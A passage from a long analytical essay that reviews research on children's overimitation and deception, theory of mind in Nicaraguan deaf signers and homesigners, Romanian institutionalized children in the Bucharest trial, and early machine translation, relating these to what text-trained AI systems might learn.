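The difference in overimitation is small in absolute terms, since even the children who failed the false-belief test copied fewer than one useless action every two rounds. The finding about winning is weaker still. It comes from at most 116 children, and is compatible with children who passed the test having anywhere from less than half to 1.7 times the odds of choosing well, compared with those who failed. The analysis also combined all four conditions. In the Even and Nice conditions, children who merely copied also made what the researchers counted as the best choice, so these conditions could do little to distinguish them from children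 who reasoned about the responder.

### Were they learning, obeying or stuck?

The adults' demonstration also explained the game, so the children may have taken it as an instruction. A review, *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, reports that children overimitate more when a situation looks like teaching or play, and may stop altogether once the experimenter says the experiment is over. They also overimitate less when the demonstrator is another child or leaves the room, and in the sticker game the demonstrator stayed.

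Baimel and colleagues reply that the demonstrator was there in every condition, so this can't explain why the conditions differed. It also can't explain why children with better theory of mind copied fewer useless steps. To find out whether children thought they had to copy, the researchers ran a follow-up with 39 more children, 19 in the Selfish condition and 20 in the Even condition. Afterwards, 17 of the 19 in the Selfish condition said they could have divided the stickers differently. The researchers add that a child who takes the demonstration as good advice, or as the proper way to play, is learning from others as their hypothesis predicts.

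The reply is fair, but the follow-up weakens the main result. Its estimates imply that just under half of the children in the Selfish condition split evenly in the first round and about two thirds did so in the fourth. These children were older on average than those in the main study, and there were only 19 of them, but by the end most were apparently no longer copying. The researchers also asked the children how to get the most stickers from someone who always took the fuller basket. In the Selfish condition, 12 children gave a relevant answer, and only four mentioned an even split. Some children may therefore have copied because they couldn't work out anything better.

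Other studies make this more plausible. *Children's strategic theory of mind* (2014) tested people from age three to adulthood in two games and found that children used sophisticated strategies by about seven. Nearly all the children in Vancouver were younger than that. According to The Conversation's *Now we know why it's so hard to deceive children*, younger children may do badly in such games because they can't resist grabbing the stickers, even if they can think strategically. *The determinants of strategic thinking in preschool children* warns that in most games for young children, fairness, culture and mimicry can hide any strategic thinking.

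Baimel and colleagues say they tried to encourage competition by calling the task a game, using real prizes and having the children play against a stranger. But the stakes were only a few stickers, and all the children came from one city, as the researchers acknowledge.

A bigger limitation is that the game doesn't measure cooperation. There are always four stickers to divide, so the players have no joint goal, and a child who copies the proposer isn't cooperating. Splitting the stickers evenly with a greedy responder only protects the child from being exploited, so it isn't exploitation either. The real chance to exploit a partner was in the Nice condition, where a child could put all four stickers in one basket and expect to keep them. The main analysis counts 3–1 and 4–0 splits together as uneven, so it doesn't show how many children tried this.

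The results favour the view that young children start by learning how others behave, but they give little evidence about whether children wish others well. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes an affiliative account, which holds that children overimitate because they want to belong to a group and be like the person they copy. But someone can want to belong to a group and still cheat outsiders. Baimel and colleagues expect people to learn the local norms first and only then to exploit others "at the edges" of those norms.

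### When children begin to deceive

Hoicka, Prouten and Matthews (2026), in *The early deception survey (EDS)*, use parents' reports to estimate that a quarter of children have tried at least one kind of deception by 10 months and half by 16 months. The University of Bristol's *Research shows some babies can grasp art of deception* gives the example of a two-year-old who pretends not to hear when told it is time to tidy up. Parents may mistake other behaviour for deception, and children's survey scores were unrelated to their performance on deception tasks in the laboratory.

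In experiments, children usually start deceiving for gain between three and four, but they can start sooner with practice. In *Young children discover how to deceive in 10 days* (Ding, Heyman and colleagues, 2018), children just under three hid a treat in one of two cups while an adult covered her eyes. The adult then asked where it was. If the child pointed to the right cup, the adult won the treat; otherwise the child won it. They played ten rounds a day for ten days. According to Gail Heyman, most of the children made no effort to deceive at first and lost every time, but within a few sessions most had discovered how to deceive and kept doing it. Children with better theory of mind and more self-control worked it out faster. So children younger than nearly all of those in Vancouver can learn to outwit an adult if they have 100 rounds instead of four and nobody has first shown them a different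 way to play.

Better understanding of minds can also cause deception. In *Theory-of-Mind Training Causes Honest Young Children to Lie*, Ding, Wellman and colleagues (2015) took three-year-olds who had been unable to lie and taught them about beliefs and other mental states. The children began to deceive consistently and were still doing so more than a month later. Children who had lessons about physical concepts instead were less inclined to lie. This is stronger evidence than the correlations from the sticker game, because the experimenters changed the children's understanding and then observed whether they lied. If Moll and Tomasello are right that children come to understand beliefs through conversation, a social upbringing equips children to deceive people as well as to work with them.

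Older children with better theory of mind also tend to be better strategists. Fe, Gill and Prowse (2018), in *Cognitive skills, strategic sophistication, and life outcomes*, tested more than 700 children aged five to twelve. Children with better theory of mind reasoned through more steps such as "she thinks that I will think". In a gift-exchange game, they were also more likely to respond to the other player's intentions. So the same ability seems to help children both compete and return favours.

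Being able to deceive someone is different from being willing to. In *A Cooperation Advantage for Theory of Mind in Children and Adults* (2021), Tsoi, Hamlin and colleagues had 120 four-year-olds play a similar hiding game with stickers. Misleading the adult won the child a sticker at the adult's expense in one version, and won each of them a sticker in the other. Younger four-year-olds misled the adult more successfully when both would gain, while older ones did equally well in both versions. Adults playing online also won more of the possible stickers when both players gained (81%) than when they played against each other (66%). The adults felt worse about deceiving a rival, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for those feelings.

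Moral worries may also affect children's scores in such games, but this is hard to establish. In *The Permission Paradox* (2026), Chadmen Tan, Xiao Pan Ding and Heyman told Singaporean children aged three to six that they were allowed to deceive. The researchers expected this to increase deception, but it reduced it. PsyPost's *Children are less likely to use deception after being given permission* suggests that the children may instead have told the truth in order to win, because they thought the adult was now expecting a trick.

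Willingness to deceive may also depend on the norms children grow up with. Stengelin, Hepach and colleagues (2020), in *Hai||om children mistrust, but do not deceive, peers with opposing self-interests*, studied 64 children aged four to eight in rural Namibia. The Hai||om were hunter-gatherers until recently and expect people to share when asked. The children played in pairs, and one child could give the other a true or false hint about where a sweet was. When only one of them could win, the children often distrusted the hints they got, so they evidently understood that a rival might mislead them. But they rarely gave false hints themselves, and the older children were no more deceptive than the younger. The norm of sharing may explain why they rarely deceived each other, but they also knew their partners well, whereas most earlier studies had used unfamiliar adults or puppets.

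## Deaf adults in Nicaragua who grew up without a shared language

Moll and Tomasello's claim that children learn about false belief through conversation is hard to test in most children, because they grow up with both company and conversation. Some deaf people in Nicaragua have grown up with plenty of company but almost no language. If living among people were enough to teach someone about false belief, these deaf people should have learned about it by adulthood.

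### A language that began in a schoolyard

Until the late 1970s, most deaf children in Nicaragua grew up among hearing people and had no sign language to learn. In 1977, according to *Theory of mind deficits in language delayed deaf subjects* (Begby, 2023), the authorities began busing deaf children to a school in Managua. The teachers tried teaching lip-reading and finger-spelled Spanish, which didn't work. But the children developed their own signs while playing together. Younger children learned these signs and added to them, and within 10 to 15 years the signs had become a new language, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

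Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, place signers who joined the community before 1984 in the first cohort and those who joined in 1984 or later in the second. The first cohort had only each other to learn from, and their early language had few signs for mental states such as thinking and knowing. The second cohort learned from the first and developed the language further. Adults find it hard to learn later additions, so the older signers usually have the simpler language.

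Other deaf Nicaraguans never joined the community. Homesigners are deaf people who have learned neither a spoken nor a signed language and communicate in gestures they invented. Gagne and Coppola (2017), in *Visible Social Interactions Do Not Support the Development of False Belief Understanding*, explain that a homesigner's relatives use these gestures with the homesigner but never with each other, and don't fully share the system. Unlike children deprived of care in institutions, homesigners have families, friends and neighbours who interact with them every day. They also engage readily with strangers and show no sign of social impairment.

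### A boy looks for his toy

In 2001 Pyers and Senghas showed short videos to eight first-cohort and ten second-cohort signers and counted the mental-state verbs in their descriptions. They also gave the signers a false-belief test that needed little language. One picture story, which Scientific American describes, has much the same plot as Maxi's. A boy moves a toy from under a bed while another boy is out of the room. The signer then picks the last picture, in which the other boy returns and looks either under the bed or in the new place. Pyers and Senghas tested most of these signers again in 2003.

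| Average per signer | First cohort | Second cohort |
|---|---|---|
| Mental-state verbs, 2001 | 1.1 | 7.2 |
| Mental-state verbs, 2003 | 3.9 | 7.4 |
| False-belief score, 2001 | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| False-belief score, 2003 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

The first cohort weren't guessing in 2001. The second cohort averaged 3.8, so if each story was worth one point, there were at least four stories, and someone choosing at random would have scored about two or more. The first cohort averaged half a point, so they must usually have picked the picture in which the boy looks where the toy really is.

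Over the next two years, the older signers' use of mental-state verbs more than tripled and their belief score rose. Tager-Flusberg (2011), in *False-belief tasks are distinct from theory of mind*, attributes the new words to contact with the younger signers. Pyers and Senghas conclude that learning language, over and above social experience, drives the development of a mature theory of mind. The older signers already had about 25 years of social experience, so two more years are unlikely to explain the change. Still, the younger signers may have taught them about beliefs in ways that had little to do with verbs.

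The gap between the cohorts narrowed partly because the second cohort's average fell, although their vocabulary stayed the same. That drop makes scores from the two years hard to compare, but it also suggests that the older signers didn't improve just because they had seen a similar test before, since practice should have helped both groups.

### Fake biscuits and a key in a matchbox

Gagne and Coppola tested four homesigners aged 26 to 35, six first-cohort signers, and eight hearing Spanish speakers who had little or no schooling. They first tested whether participants could tell what another person sees. The experimenter held up two pictures back to back, a cat on one side and a cap on the other, and asked participants which one she could see. Next she put a mug or a toy truck on a turntable and asked which of four photographs matched her view of it.

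Next, in the false-photograph task, the experimenter took an instant photograph of a toy duck on a chair and laid it face down to develop. She then replaced the duck with a truck and asked what the photograph would show. As in the story of Maxi's chocolate, the person has to keep an out-of-date version of the world separate from the present one, but here the out-of-date version is a picture rather than a belief.

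In the false-belief task, the participants first fell for two tricks. They chose the fullest of three plates of biscuits and found that its four biscuits were ceramic. They matched a matchbox with a candle or cigarettes and found a key inside the matchbox. Then a newcomer, secretly part of the research team, faced the same choices, and the participants earned five córdobas (about 20 US cents) for each choice they predicted correctly.

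| | Homesigners | First-cohort signers | Unschooled Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the other person sees | All correct | All correct | All correct |
| How it looks from her side | Above chance | Above chance | Above chance |
| False photograph | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 7 of 7 |
| Fake biscuits | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 4 of 8 |
| Key in the matchbox | 0 of 4 | 1 of 6 | 3 of 8 |

Every homesigner predicted that the newcomer would choose the plate with two real biscuits and match the matchbox with the padlock, which is what they would now do themselves. They can't have forgotten the tricks, because then they would have given the right answer. Once the newcomer had discovered each trick, they all predicted his next choice correctly. Gagne and Coppola infer that homesigners understand that someone who has seen a thing knows about it, but may not understand that someone who hasn't seen it doesn't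 know.

Five of the six first-cohort signers had taken the same test ten years earlier and had not improved since. So whatever they gained between 2001 and 2003 did not carry over to every kind of belief test.

### What four people can show

Four of the twelve homesigners and Spanish speakers passed the biscuit test, all of them Spanish speakers. If the passes had fallen at random among the twelve, all four would have gone to Spanish speakers about 14% of the time. The result suggests a difference between the groups but isn't enough on its own to establish one.

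Homesigners also lack a language, a signing community and schooling, so Gagne and Coppola included the Spanish speakers to separate the effect of schooling from the other two. Schooling isn't necessary to pass, since several of the Spanish speakers passed without it, nor is it sufficient, since half of the first-cohort signers failed the biscuit test despite at least six years of school.

Begby thinks the Spanish speakers' scores discredit the whole experiment. They were ordinary working adults, yet they did worse than one would expect of five-year-olds, most of whom haven't been to school either. Gagne and Coppola suggest that these adults spend most of their time with familiar people, who fill in whatever they miss, so they get little practice working out what a stranger thinks. Even so, a test that half of a group of competent adults fail is a poor guide to what the homesigners lack. Gagne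 and Coppola also point out that hearing experimenters ran the tests. Deaf people often find that hearing people know things they don't, so the homesigners may have overestimated what the newcomer knew.

Studies outside Nicaragua have tested larger samples. In *Signposts to Development*, Woolfe, Want and Siegal report two studies, of 100 and 39 children, comparing deaf children of signing parents with deaf children of hearing parents, who usually learn to sign late. The late signers did worse on picture tests of belief, even after allowing for differences in grammar, spatial ability and mental control. Both groups were deaf, so deafness itself wasn't the cause. In *Reduced neural selectivity for mental states in deaf children with delayed exposure*, Richardson, Koster-Hale and colleagues (2020) report brain scans showing a less specialised response to other people's thoughts in children who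 were exposed to sign language late.

The results from Peru are less clear. Gagne, Goico and colleagues (2018), in *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not*, tested 35 deaf people aged 6 to 22. All but one passed the false-photograph task, but only seven passed the belief test based on appearances and eleven passed the one with unexpected contents. Older participants with more years of language were more likely to pass the appearance test, but language experience didn't predict success on the unexpected-contents test. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning Skills* describes a study of deaf young adults in which the age they learned to sign made no reliable difference, but notes that the testing method may have distorted the results.

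### Too late, or too little to learn

Morgan and Kegl (2006), in *Nicaraguan Sign Language and Theory of Mind*, tested 22 deaf people at a school in Bluefields, on the eastern coast, where fluent adults taught the language. Eleven had started learning it by the age of 10 and eleven between 12 and 33. In one false-belief item, a boy is fishing, and a flap hides what is on his hook. The participant lifts the flap, sees an old boot, and chooses what belongs in the boy's thought bubble. Ten of the eleven early learners passed these items, compared with four of the eleven late learners. The number of years a person had been signing made no reliable difference.

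Morgan and Kegl suggest that going without language until after age 10 can do lasting harm to the understanding of false belief. Their data are evidence against a strict cut-off, because four late learners passed, three of whom had started at 14 and one at 29.

Begby sees a contradiction because Morgan and Kegl's results suggest that the age of first exposure matters, while Pyers and Senghas's suggest that vocabulary does. But a learner may need both an early start and a rich enough language. The first-cohort signers whom Gagne and Coppola tested had started between the ages of two and five, but there was hardly any language to learn at the time. The late learners in Bluefields did have a developed language to learn.

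Morgan and Kegl also asked people to retell a silent cartoon. A rich woman drops some banknotes without noticing. Mr Koumal sees this and is torn between keeping them and giving them back, while a beggar takes them behind his back. Of the eight mental states in the story, early learners mentioned 6.6 on average and late learners 5.6, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Even people who had failed the belief test described characters wanting, doubting and deciding. They tended to leave out that the woman didn't know about her loss and that the beggar had deceived Mr Koumal. *Referential shift in Nicaraguan Sign Language* also reports that first-cohort signers switched between characters' perspectives as readily as second-cohort signers. The difficulty seems limited to cases where someone is ignorant or mistaken.

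### Why talk about thinking might help

Language may matter most in those cases because a sentence can easily express a mistaken belief. A drawing can show a boot or a fish, but it needs something extra to show that a boy mistakes one for the other. The sentence "Miriam said that she baked the bread" can be true even if Miriam never baked any. De Villiers and de Villiers (2025), in *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*, argue that sentences of this form give children a way to hold a false statement in mind as someone else's view.

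Young children find such sentences hard. When three-year-olds are told that a woman said there was a bug in her cereal, but that it was really a raisin, and are then asked what she *said* was there, they tend to answer "a raisin". De Villiers and de Villiers tested 258 American children aged three to five at the beginning and end of a preschool year. Children who understood these sentences better did better on 14 questions about false belief, even after the researchers accounted for vocabulary, self-control and earlier belief scores. Teaching children such sentences has also improved their belief scores in some experiments, though others were inconclusive. The link is weaker in Cantonese, which marks these clauses much less clearly.

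Vocabulary and conversation also seem to matter. Morgan and Kegl cite a 2002 study by Ted Ruffman and others, who recorded mothers looking at picture books with their three- and four-year-olds. The more the mothers used words such as "think", "know" and "hope", the better their children later did on theory-of-mind tests. The study did not test whether such words have a similar effect on language models.

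Westra (2016), in *Pragmatic Development and the False Belief Task*, argues instead that children have the concept of belief from early on, and that conversation helps them see what the test is about. That could explain why children in talkative families pass sooner. The explanation fits the homesigners less well, since they had just experienced both tricks and could earn money by predicting correctly.

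### Do babies track beliefs?

If babies can follow what others believe, that ability can't come entirely from language. In 2005 Kristine Onishi and Renée Baillargeon reported that 15-month-olds looked longer when a person acted against her own false belief, for instance by reaching for an object in its new location though she hadn't seen it moved. In other experiments, toddlers looked to where a mistaken person would search before she did so, or helped someone in a way that took account of what that person hadn't seen.

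De Villiers and de Villiers warn that many laboratories have failed to repeat these findings. Babies might also pass the tests by using a simple rule, such as that people go where they last saw something. Gagne and Coppola cite research in which deaf infants had difficulty with such tests at 17 months, so even this early ability may depend partly on conversation. They suggest testing homesigners by tracking their eyes instead of asking for an answer. A homesigner who looked toward the fake biscuits before marking the real ones would be following the newcomer's belief without being able to use it to make a deliberate prediction.

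### Getting along without passing the test

People can fail a false-belief test and still cooperate. Begby points out that homesigners catch a partner's eye before gesturing, take turns, and repeat or change a gesture when the partner looks puzzled. All of this requires attention to what the other person has and hasn't understood. The first cohort created a language together as children, although many of them were still failing false-belief tests as adults. Deception doesn't seem to depend on passing these tests either. De Villiers and de Villiers describe deaf children, taught to speak rather than sign, who did as well as hearing children in games of deception but lagged behind them on false belief.

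The Nicaraguan evidence concerns only part of social understanding. Ordinary life among people seems to teach what others want and what they can see. People who have heard or seen others talk about thoughts probably find it easier to recognise that someone is mistaken and to predict what that person will do as a result.

This makes it harder to separate learning from people from learning from language, because children learn some of what people teach them through talk. A system trained on text gets an enormous amount of that talk, but none of the shared meals, work and play that homesigners have. Nobody in Nicaragua has had language without company, though, so these studies don't show how much talk would teach on its own.

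## Children raised in Romanian institutions

Unlike the Nicaraguan homesigners, who had responsive families but no shared language, young children in Romania's institutions around 2000 lived among other people and heard some speech, but got little individual attention from adults. The Bucharest Early Intervention Project placed a randomly chosen half of the children it enrolled with foster families and has followed both groups into adulthood. If children learn to get on with others through responsive care, those who moved should have done better socially than those who stayed.

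### Twelve children to a caregiver

The institutions gave children food, shelter and basic medical care. *Attachment in Institutionalized and Community Children in Romania* (Zeanah, Smyke and colleagues, 2005) reports that there was typically one caregiver for every 12 children, and that in one large institution as many as 17 caregivers were responsible for the same child in a single week. When one unit there cut this number to four, its children showed fewer signs of disturbed attachment than children in another unit. Being cared for by the same few people seems to matter to small children.

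Zeanah and colleagues also filmed each child with a favourite caregiver for an hour and a half. They rated how well the caregiver responded to the child, for example whether she soothed the child's crying or handled the child mechanically, without talking. Children whose caregivers responded better had more fully developed attachments, but the amount of interaction was not reliably related to attachment. This is only a correlation, and caregivers may find it easier to respond to a livelier child.

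### Drawing numbers from a hat

Earlier studies mostly followed children whom families had adopted out of institutions. Families may choose the healthiest children, so a child who does well after adoption might have done well anyway. The Bucharest researchers avoided this problem by assigning children at random. They screened 187 children, excluded 51 for medical reasons and enrolled the remaining 136, aged 6 to 31 months. They drew the children's numbers from a hat, sending 68 to foster families and leaving 68 in "care as usual". The two groups should have differed only by chance at the start, so a reliable difference later is evidence that foster care caused it.

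The researchers also recruited 72 children of similar age who lived with their own families. They did not assign children to this group at random, so differences in poverty, care during pregnancy or genes may partly explain why this group did better than the others.

Leaving children in institutions for a study raises an ethical problem. *Psychiatric Outcomes in Young Children with a History of Institutionalization* (Bos, Zeanah and colleagues, 2011) explains that Romania had almost no foster care when the project began and had banned most international adoption. The researchers recruited, trained and paid the foster parents themselves, and they agreed not to stop officials from moving any child out of an institution. By the time Bos and colleagues wrote, only 20 of the 68 children in the usual-care group still lived in one.

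The researchers count every child in the group to which they were originally randomly assigned. This keeps the comparison fair but probably makes foster care look less effective than it was, because many usual-care children also ended up in families. By about age 12, children in the usual-care group had spent an average of 44% of their lives in institutions, compared with 15% for those in the foster-care group. The trial therefore compares a longer period of deprivation with a shorter one. No group went without a family throughout childhood, and the foster-care children were 22 months old on average when they moved to foster care.

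### Attachment to one person, and going off with a stranger

Attachment is a young child's bond with a particular person, whom the child goes to for comfort. Researchers usually assess it with the Strange Situation, a procedure in which the caregiver leaves the child in an unfamiliar room, sometimes with a stranger, and then comes back. A securely attached child explores while the caregiver is there and goes to her when upset.

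Before the draw, 74% of the family-raised children were securely attached to their mothers, compared with 19% of the institutional children, whom the researchers tested with a favourite caregiver. The difference was greater than these percentages show, because all 50 family-raised children in this analysis had fully formed attachments, but only three of the 95 institutional children did, and nine showed no attachment behaviour at all. By 42 months, 49% of the foster-care group were securely attached, compared with 18% of the usual-care group and 65% of the family-raised children.

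These attachments show that children can form a close bond after a very poor start. Signs of emotional withdrawal also fell in the foster-care group, to the level of the family-raised children. But attachment falls short of cooperation, because a child who runs to a caregiver for comfort wants something from her, much as Kanzi did when he pressed his symbols.

Many institutional children were also as friendly to strangers as to people they knew, and foster care did less to change this. When the children were four and a half, an unfamiliar research assistant came to the door and said, "Come with me. I have something to show you." Most children in the usual-care group went with him, and almost none of the family-raised children did. The foster-care group fell somewhere in between (Fox, Nelson and Zeanah, 2017, *The Effects of Psychosocial Deprivation on Attachment*). Many of these children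 still took an interest in people. They may not have learned whom to trust, or they may have learned from a succession of caregivers that going along with a new adult is normal.

### Classmates and concern for others

*Effects of early intervention and the moderating effects of brain activity* (Almas, Degnan and colleagues, 2012) reports how teachers rated the children's social skills at age eight. Teachers rated children who had joined a foster family before 20 months of age as highly as family-raised children. They gave lower ratings to children who had joined one later and to those in the usual-care group.

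The results at age 12 were more discouraging. *Early deprivation disruption of associative learning is a developmental pathway to depression* (Sheridan, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2018) reports teachers' ratings of how well the children got on with their peers, on a scale from 1 to 4. The foster-care group averaged 3.23 and the usual-care group 3.22, while the family-raised children averaged 3.71. Caregivers' ratings showed a similar pattern. The questions covered acceptance, rejection and bullying, so the scores depend partly on how classmates treated a child, and classmates can be unkind to a foster child who has done nothing wrong. Tomasello and Gonzalez-Cabrera may be right that children learn to cooperate as equals mainly from each other, but these children had many peers in the institutions, and that did not make up for what they lacked.

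None of this measures cooperation directly. The tests Bos and colleagues list for children up to age eight include no false-belief test or cooperation game, so most of the evidence is adults' opinions of the children.

The closest measure of cooperative motivation is a questionnaire about callous-unemotional traits, such as a lack of guilt or concern for others, which parents filled in when the children were 12. According to *Childhood Experiences of Alternative Care and Callousness/Unemotionality*, the two groups' scores did not differ reliably, but children in the usual-care group were about seven times as likely to score above a cut-off for high callousness. Foster care may have prevented some of the more extreme cases, though a result that appears only with a cut-off is less certain. The effect was stronger in boys, and for them it seemed to come partly from how caregivers had responded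 to their distress at 42 months. Caregivers' warmth made no detectable difference. The same review describes a separate trial that tried to teach compassion to teenagers in foster care. Six weeks of group training made no measurable difference, but that is short compared with years of family life.

In adolescence, the foster-care group did better than the usual-care group in some areas. *Foster Care Leads to Lower Irritability Among Adolescents* (Niu, Buzzell and colleagues, 2024) found that its members were less quick to anger at 16. The latest results, reported in *Severe early deprivation leaves lasting mark on life skills 16 years later* (Hedrih, 2026), cover practical skills at nearly 19, such as self-care, communication and dealing with people. In these skills, the foster-care group functioned like typical 15-year-olds and the usual-care group like children of twelve and a half. The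 foster-care group's advantage was largest in communication and social skills, but both groups were still well behind the family-raised participants.

### Language and IQ

The children did not catch up in other ways, which suggests that learning to deal with people was not their main problem. In *Foster care leads to sustained cognitive gains following severe early deprivation*, Humphreys, King and colleagues found that at 18 the foster-care group's average IQ was about nine points higher than the usual-care group's but 21 points lower than that of the family-raised participants. In *Psychosocial deprivation and receptive language ability*, Humphreys, Machlin and colleagues (2020) found that at the same age the foster-care group scored five points higher than the usual-care group on a vocabulary test, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

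In the table, the last column divides the foster-care group's advantage over the usual-care group by the family-raised group's advantage over the usual-care group.

| | Usual care | Foster care | Family-raised | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Securely attached at 42 months | 18% | 49% | 65% | 67% |
| Peer relations at 12 (1 to 4, teachers) | 3.22 | 3.23 | 3.71 | 2% |
| Irritability at 16 (0 to 12) | 3.82 | 2.59 | 1.29 | 49% |
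| Vocabulary at 18 | 84 | 89 | 105 | 24% |
| IQ at 18 | 65 | 73 | 95 | 29% |

The shares are rough, because the groups were small and the institutions may not have caused all of each gap. But foster care helped most with the bond between child and caregiver, which the foster parents' training was meant to improve. It apparently did nothing for relations with other children at age 12. Good care from adults in early childhood may not be enough to teach a child to get on with peers. Or peer relations may suffer from so many kinds of difficulty that easing a few makes little difference.

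### Piñatas and a hidden pattern

When a baby in a family cries or babbles, somebody usually responds. Sheridan and colleagues propose that such exchanges teach babies to notice which events go together, and above all that their own actions can bring rewards. A baby who gets no response has less to learn from. On this view, deprivation weakens basic learning, which then causes emotional and social problems.

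They tested this with two computer tasks at about age 12. In one, children hit cartoon piñatas by pressing a key at the right moment. Each piñata showed how many stars it was worth, from none to four, and the stars counted toward a $10 prize. The family-raised and foster-care groups became more accurate when more stars were at stake, while the usual-care group improved less. In the other task, children pressed the key that matched a number on the screen. The numbers were random in some blocks and followed a repeating sequence of ten in others. Children who picked up the sequence, even without realising it, became more accurate in the blocks that used it. The foster-care group learned the sequence better than the usual-care group, though not as well as the family-raised children.

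Children were assigned to foster care at random, so these results are good evidence that family care improves both kinds of learning. The evidence that learning in turn affects social life is much weaker. Children who responded less to rewards had more symptoms of depression, but their relations with peers were not reliably worse. Children who learned the number sequence less well did have worse peer relations, and Sheridan and colleagues suggest that deprivation leads to trouble with peers partly by impairing this kind of learning.

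But teachers rated the children at about the same age as the children did the tasks, so the correlation doesn't show which came first. Something else, such as general ability, could also explain both. The foster-care group learned the sequence better too, but didn't get on any better with peers. If better learning did help them get on with peers, the benefit was too small to detect or something else in their lives cancelled it out.

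### Too many injuries at once

To show that children learn cooperation from responsive company, a study would have to remove that company and leave everything else intact, but the institutions also harmed children in other ways. A twelve-year-old with a low IQ, a small vocabulary and a short temper may be unable to follow the rules of a game, and other children may leave her out for that reason alone. Foster care also changed many things at once, and Humphreys, King and colleagues acknowledge that better food, schools or neighbourhoods could have contributed to the gain in IQ. They estimate that the quality of early caregiving accounts for 49% of that gain and secure attachment for 71%. These shares overlap because better caregiving also made children more securely attached.

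Some evidence suggests that the social difficulties are more than a by-product of low intelligence. A few children from such institutions develop quasi-autism, which resembles autism but usually comes with more interest in other people and more flexible communication. *The adult outcome of childhood quasi autism* reports that these difficulties can last into adulthood even when the deprivation ended early. People who had them as children did worse as adults even after the researchers accounted for IQ and attention problems. This makes it more plausible that deprivation specifically affects social development, but it doesn't show which part of the missing care was responsible.

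These children are also a poor model for a system trained on text because the harm to them was so broad. Without responsive care, they fell behind in vocabulary and reasoning as well as in social life. A language model has a huge vocabulary despite having had no such care, so it can evidently learn words without the exchanges that a baby needs. The children's social difficulties are therefore weak evidence that the model will have the same difficulties.

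### Does it have to happen early?

Several results from Bucharest suggest that there is a sensitive period in the first two years of life, when experience has an especially strong and lasting effect on development. Children who joined foster families before 24 months were more likely to be securely attached at 42 months than those who joined later, and those who joined before 20 months had better social skills at eight. Fox and colleagues report that, at eight, the brain activity of children who had joined families before 24 months was indistinguishable from that of family-raised children, whereas those who joined later still showed weaker activity in one frequency band.

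Many of these differences did not last or did not appear on other measures. By age 12, the age at which children had moved no longer made a difference to that measure of brain activity. It also made no detectable difference to irritability at 16 or vocabulary at 18. Each month's delay was associated with an IQ about 0.8 points lower at 18, or roughly ten points for a year's delay, but the estimate is imprecise and the true figure could be close to zero.

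The researchers also didn't randomly assign the age at which each child moved to foster care. A child who moved at 28 months had usually spent longer in an institution than one who moved at 12 months, so the amount of deprivation may have mattered more than its timing. All the foster-care children moved before they were three, so the trial can't show how much a family would help a child of six.

Even if human brains have a sensitive period for social learning, a machine need not have one. Developers can return to an earlier saved version of a model and train it on something else, which is impossible with a child. They can also add new kinds of training late in a model's development. They would have to test each system to find out whether it becomes harder to change as training goes on.

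## Machine translation, a language skill learned without social life

Language models learn a huge vocabulary without the care a baby needs, but using language well takes more than knowing words. Translation is a harder test because a translator has to work out what someone meant and express it in a way that suits other readers. In the early years of computing, some researchers thought no machine could do this without knowing the world as people do.

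### The box in the pen

The philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the first person to work full time on machine translation, came to think that the field's goal was unattainable. In *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960), he describes a boy called John who looks for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen."

Readers know at once that the box was in a playpen, because a toy box is bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen. The story doesn't mention these sizes. A translator into French has to choose between *plume*, for writing, and *parc*, for a playpen. Grammar doesn't help, since both words are nouns, and the other words in the story help only a little, because a child with a toy box may well have a writing pen too. Bar-Hillel claimed that no "existing or imaginable program" could get this right, except by a trick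 that would fail on the next example.

The mathematician Warren Weaver suggested in 1949 that a machine could settle a word's meaning by looking at enough words on either side. Bar-Hillel answered that this works for human readers because they already know about things like toy boxes. When his colleagues suggested giving the machine such facts, he replied that it would need a "universal encyclopedia", and that people know infinitely many things because they infer most of them. Someone who knows there are eight chairs in a room also knows there are more than five and fewer than nine, without having stored either fact. Nobody had a serious proposal for making a machine draw such inferences when a person would.

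He also warned against being impressed by early progress. A program might narrow tens of thousands of possible English versions of a Russian sentence until only four words are in doubt, with three options each. That would still leave 81 versions (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), and he expected every attempt to complete the last few percent of the work to fail. Two years later, Bar-Hillel (1962) wrote that it now seemed quite certain that fully automatic translation would never approach the quality of a qualified human's work, even for scientific texts.

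His argument has the same form as the last two steps of the argument about cooperation: language alone doesn't supply a view of the world, so a machine with only language will lack one. But the missing knowledge in his example is about objects, not people. He had come closer to the idea of a social upbringing in *Can Translation Be Mechanized?* (1954). There he wrote that a novel's translator should preferably have lived among speakers of its language, and should know the social situation at the time and place of the story.

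### Learning from translations

The first systems relied on dictionaries and grammar rules that people wrote by hand. Around 1990, Peter Brown and his colleagues at IBM instead had a computer learn from the records of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The computer first had to work out which English and French words corresponded, a step called word alignment.

For example, the program could be given two sentence pairs, "the house" with "la maison" and "the flower" with "la fleur". At the start, it treats all three French words as equally likely translations of any English word. In each round, it divides the credit for each French word among the English words in the same pair, in proportion to its current probabilities. It then adds up the credit and rescales the totals so that the probabilities for each English word sum to one.

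| Probability that | At the start | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| "the" becomes "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| "the" becomes "maison" | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| "house" becomes "maison" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| "house" becomes "la" | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.43 |

"La" becomes a more likely match for "the" because the two occur together in both pairs. This makes "maison" a better match for "house" than "la" is, and further rounds widen the gap without anyone telling the program what a house is.

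These probabilities alone can't settle what "pen" means, because they are the same wherever the word appears. IBM's method therefore added a second model, which scored how natural the output was, and later systems also stored whole phrases. If "in the pen" had occurred mostly in texts about sheep and pigs, such a system would translate "pen" as an enclosure, without any notion of size. But these systems translated one sentence at a time and considered only a few words together, so John's search for his toy box two sentences earlier couldn't affect the translation.

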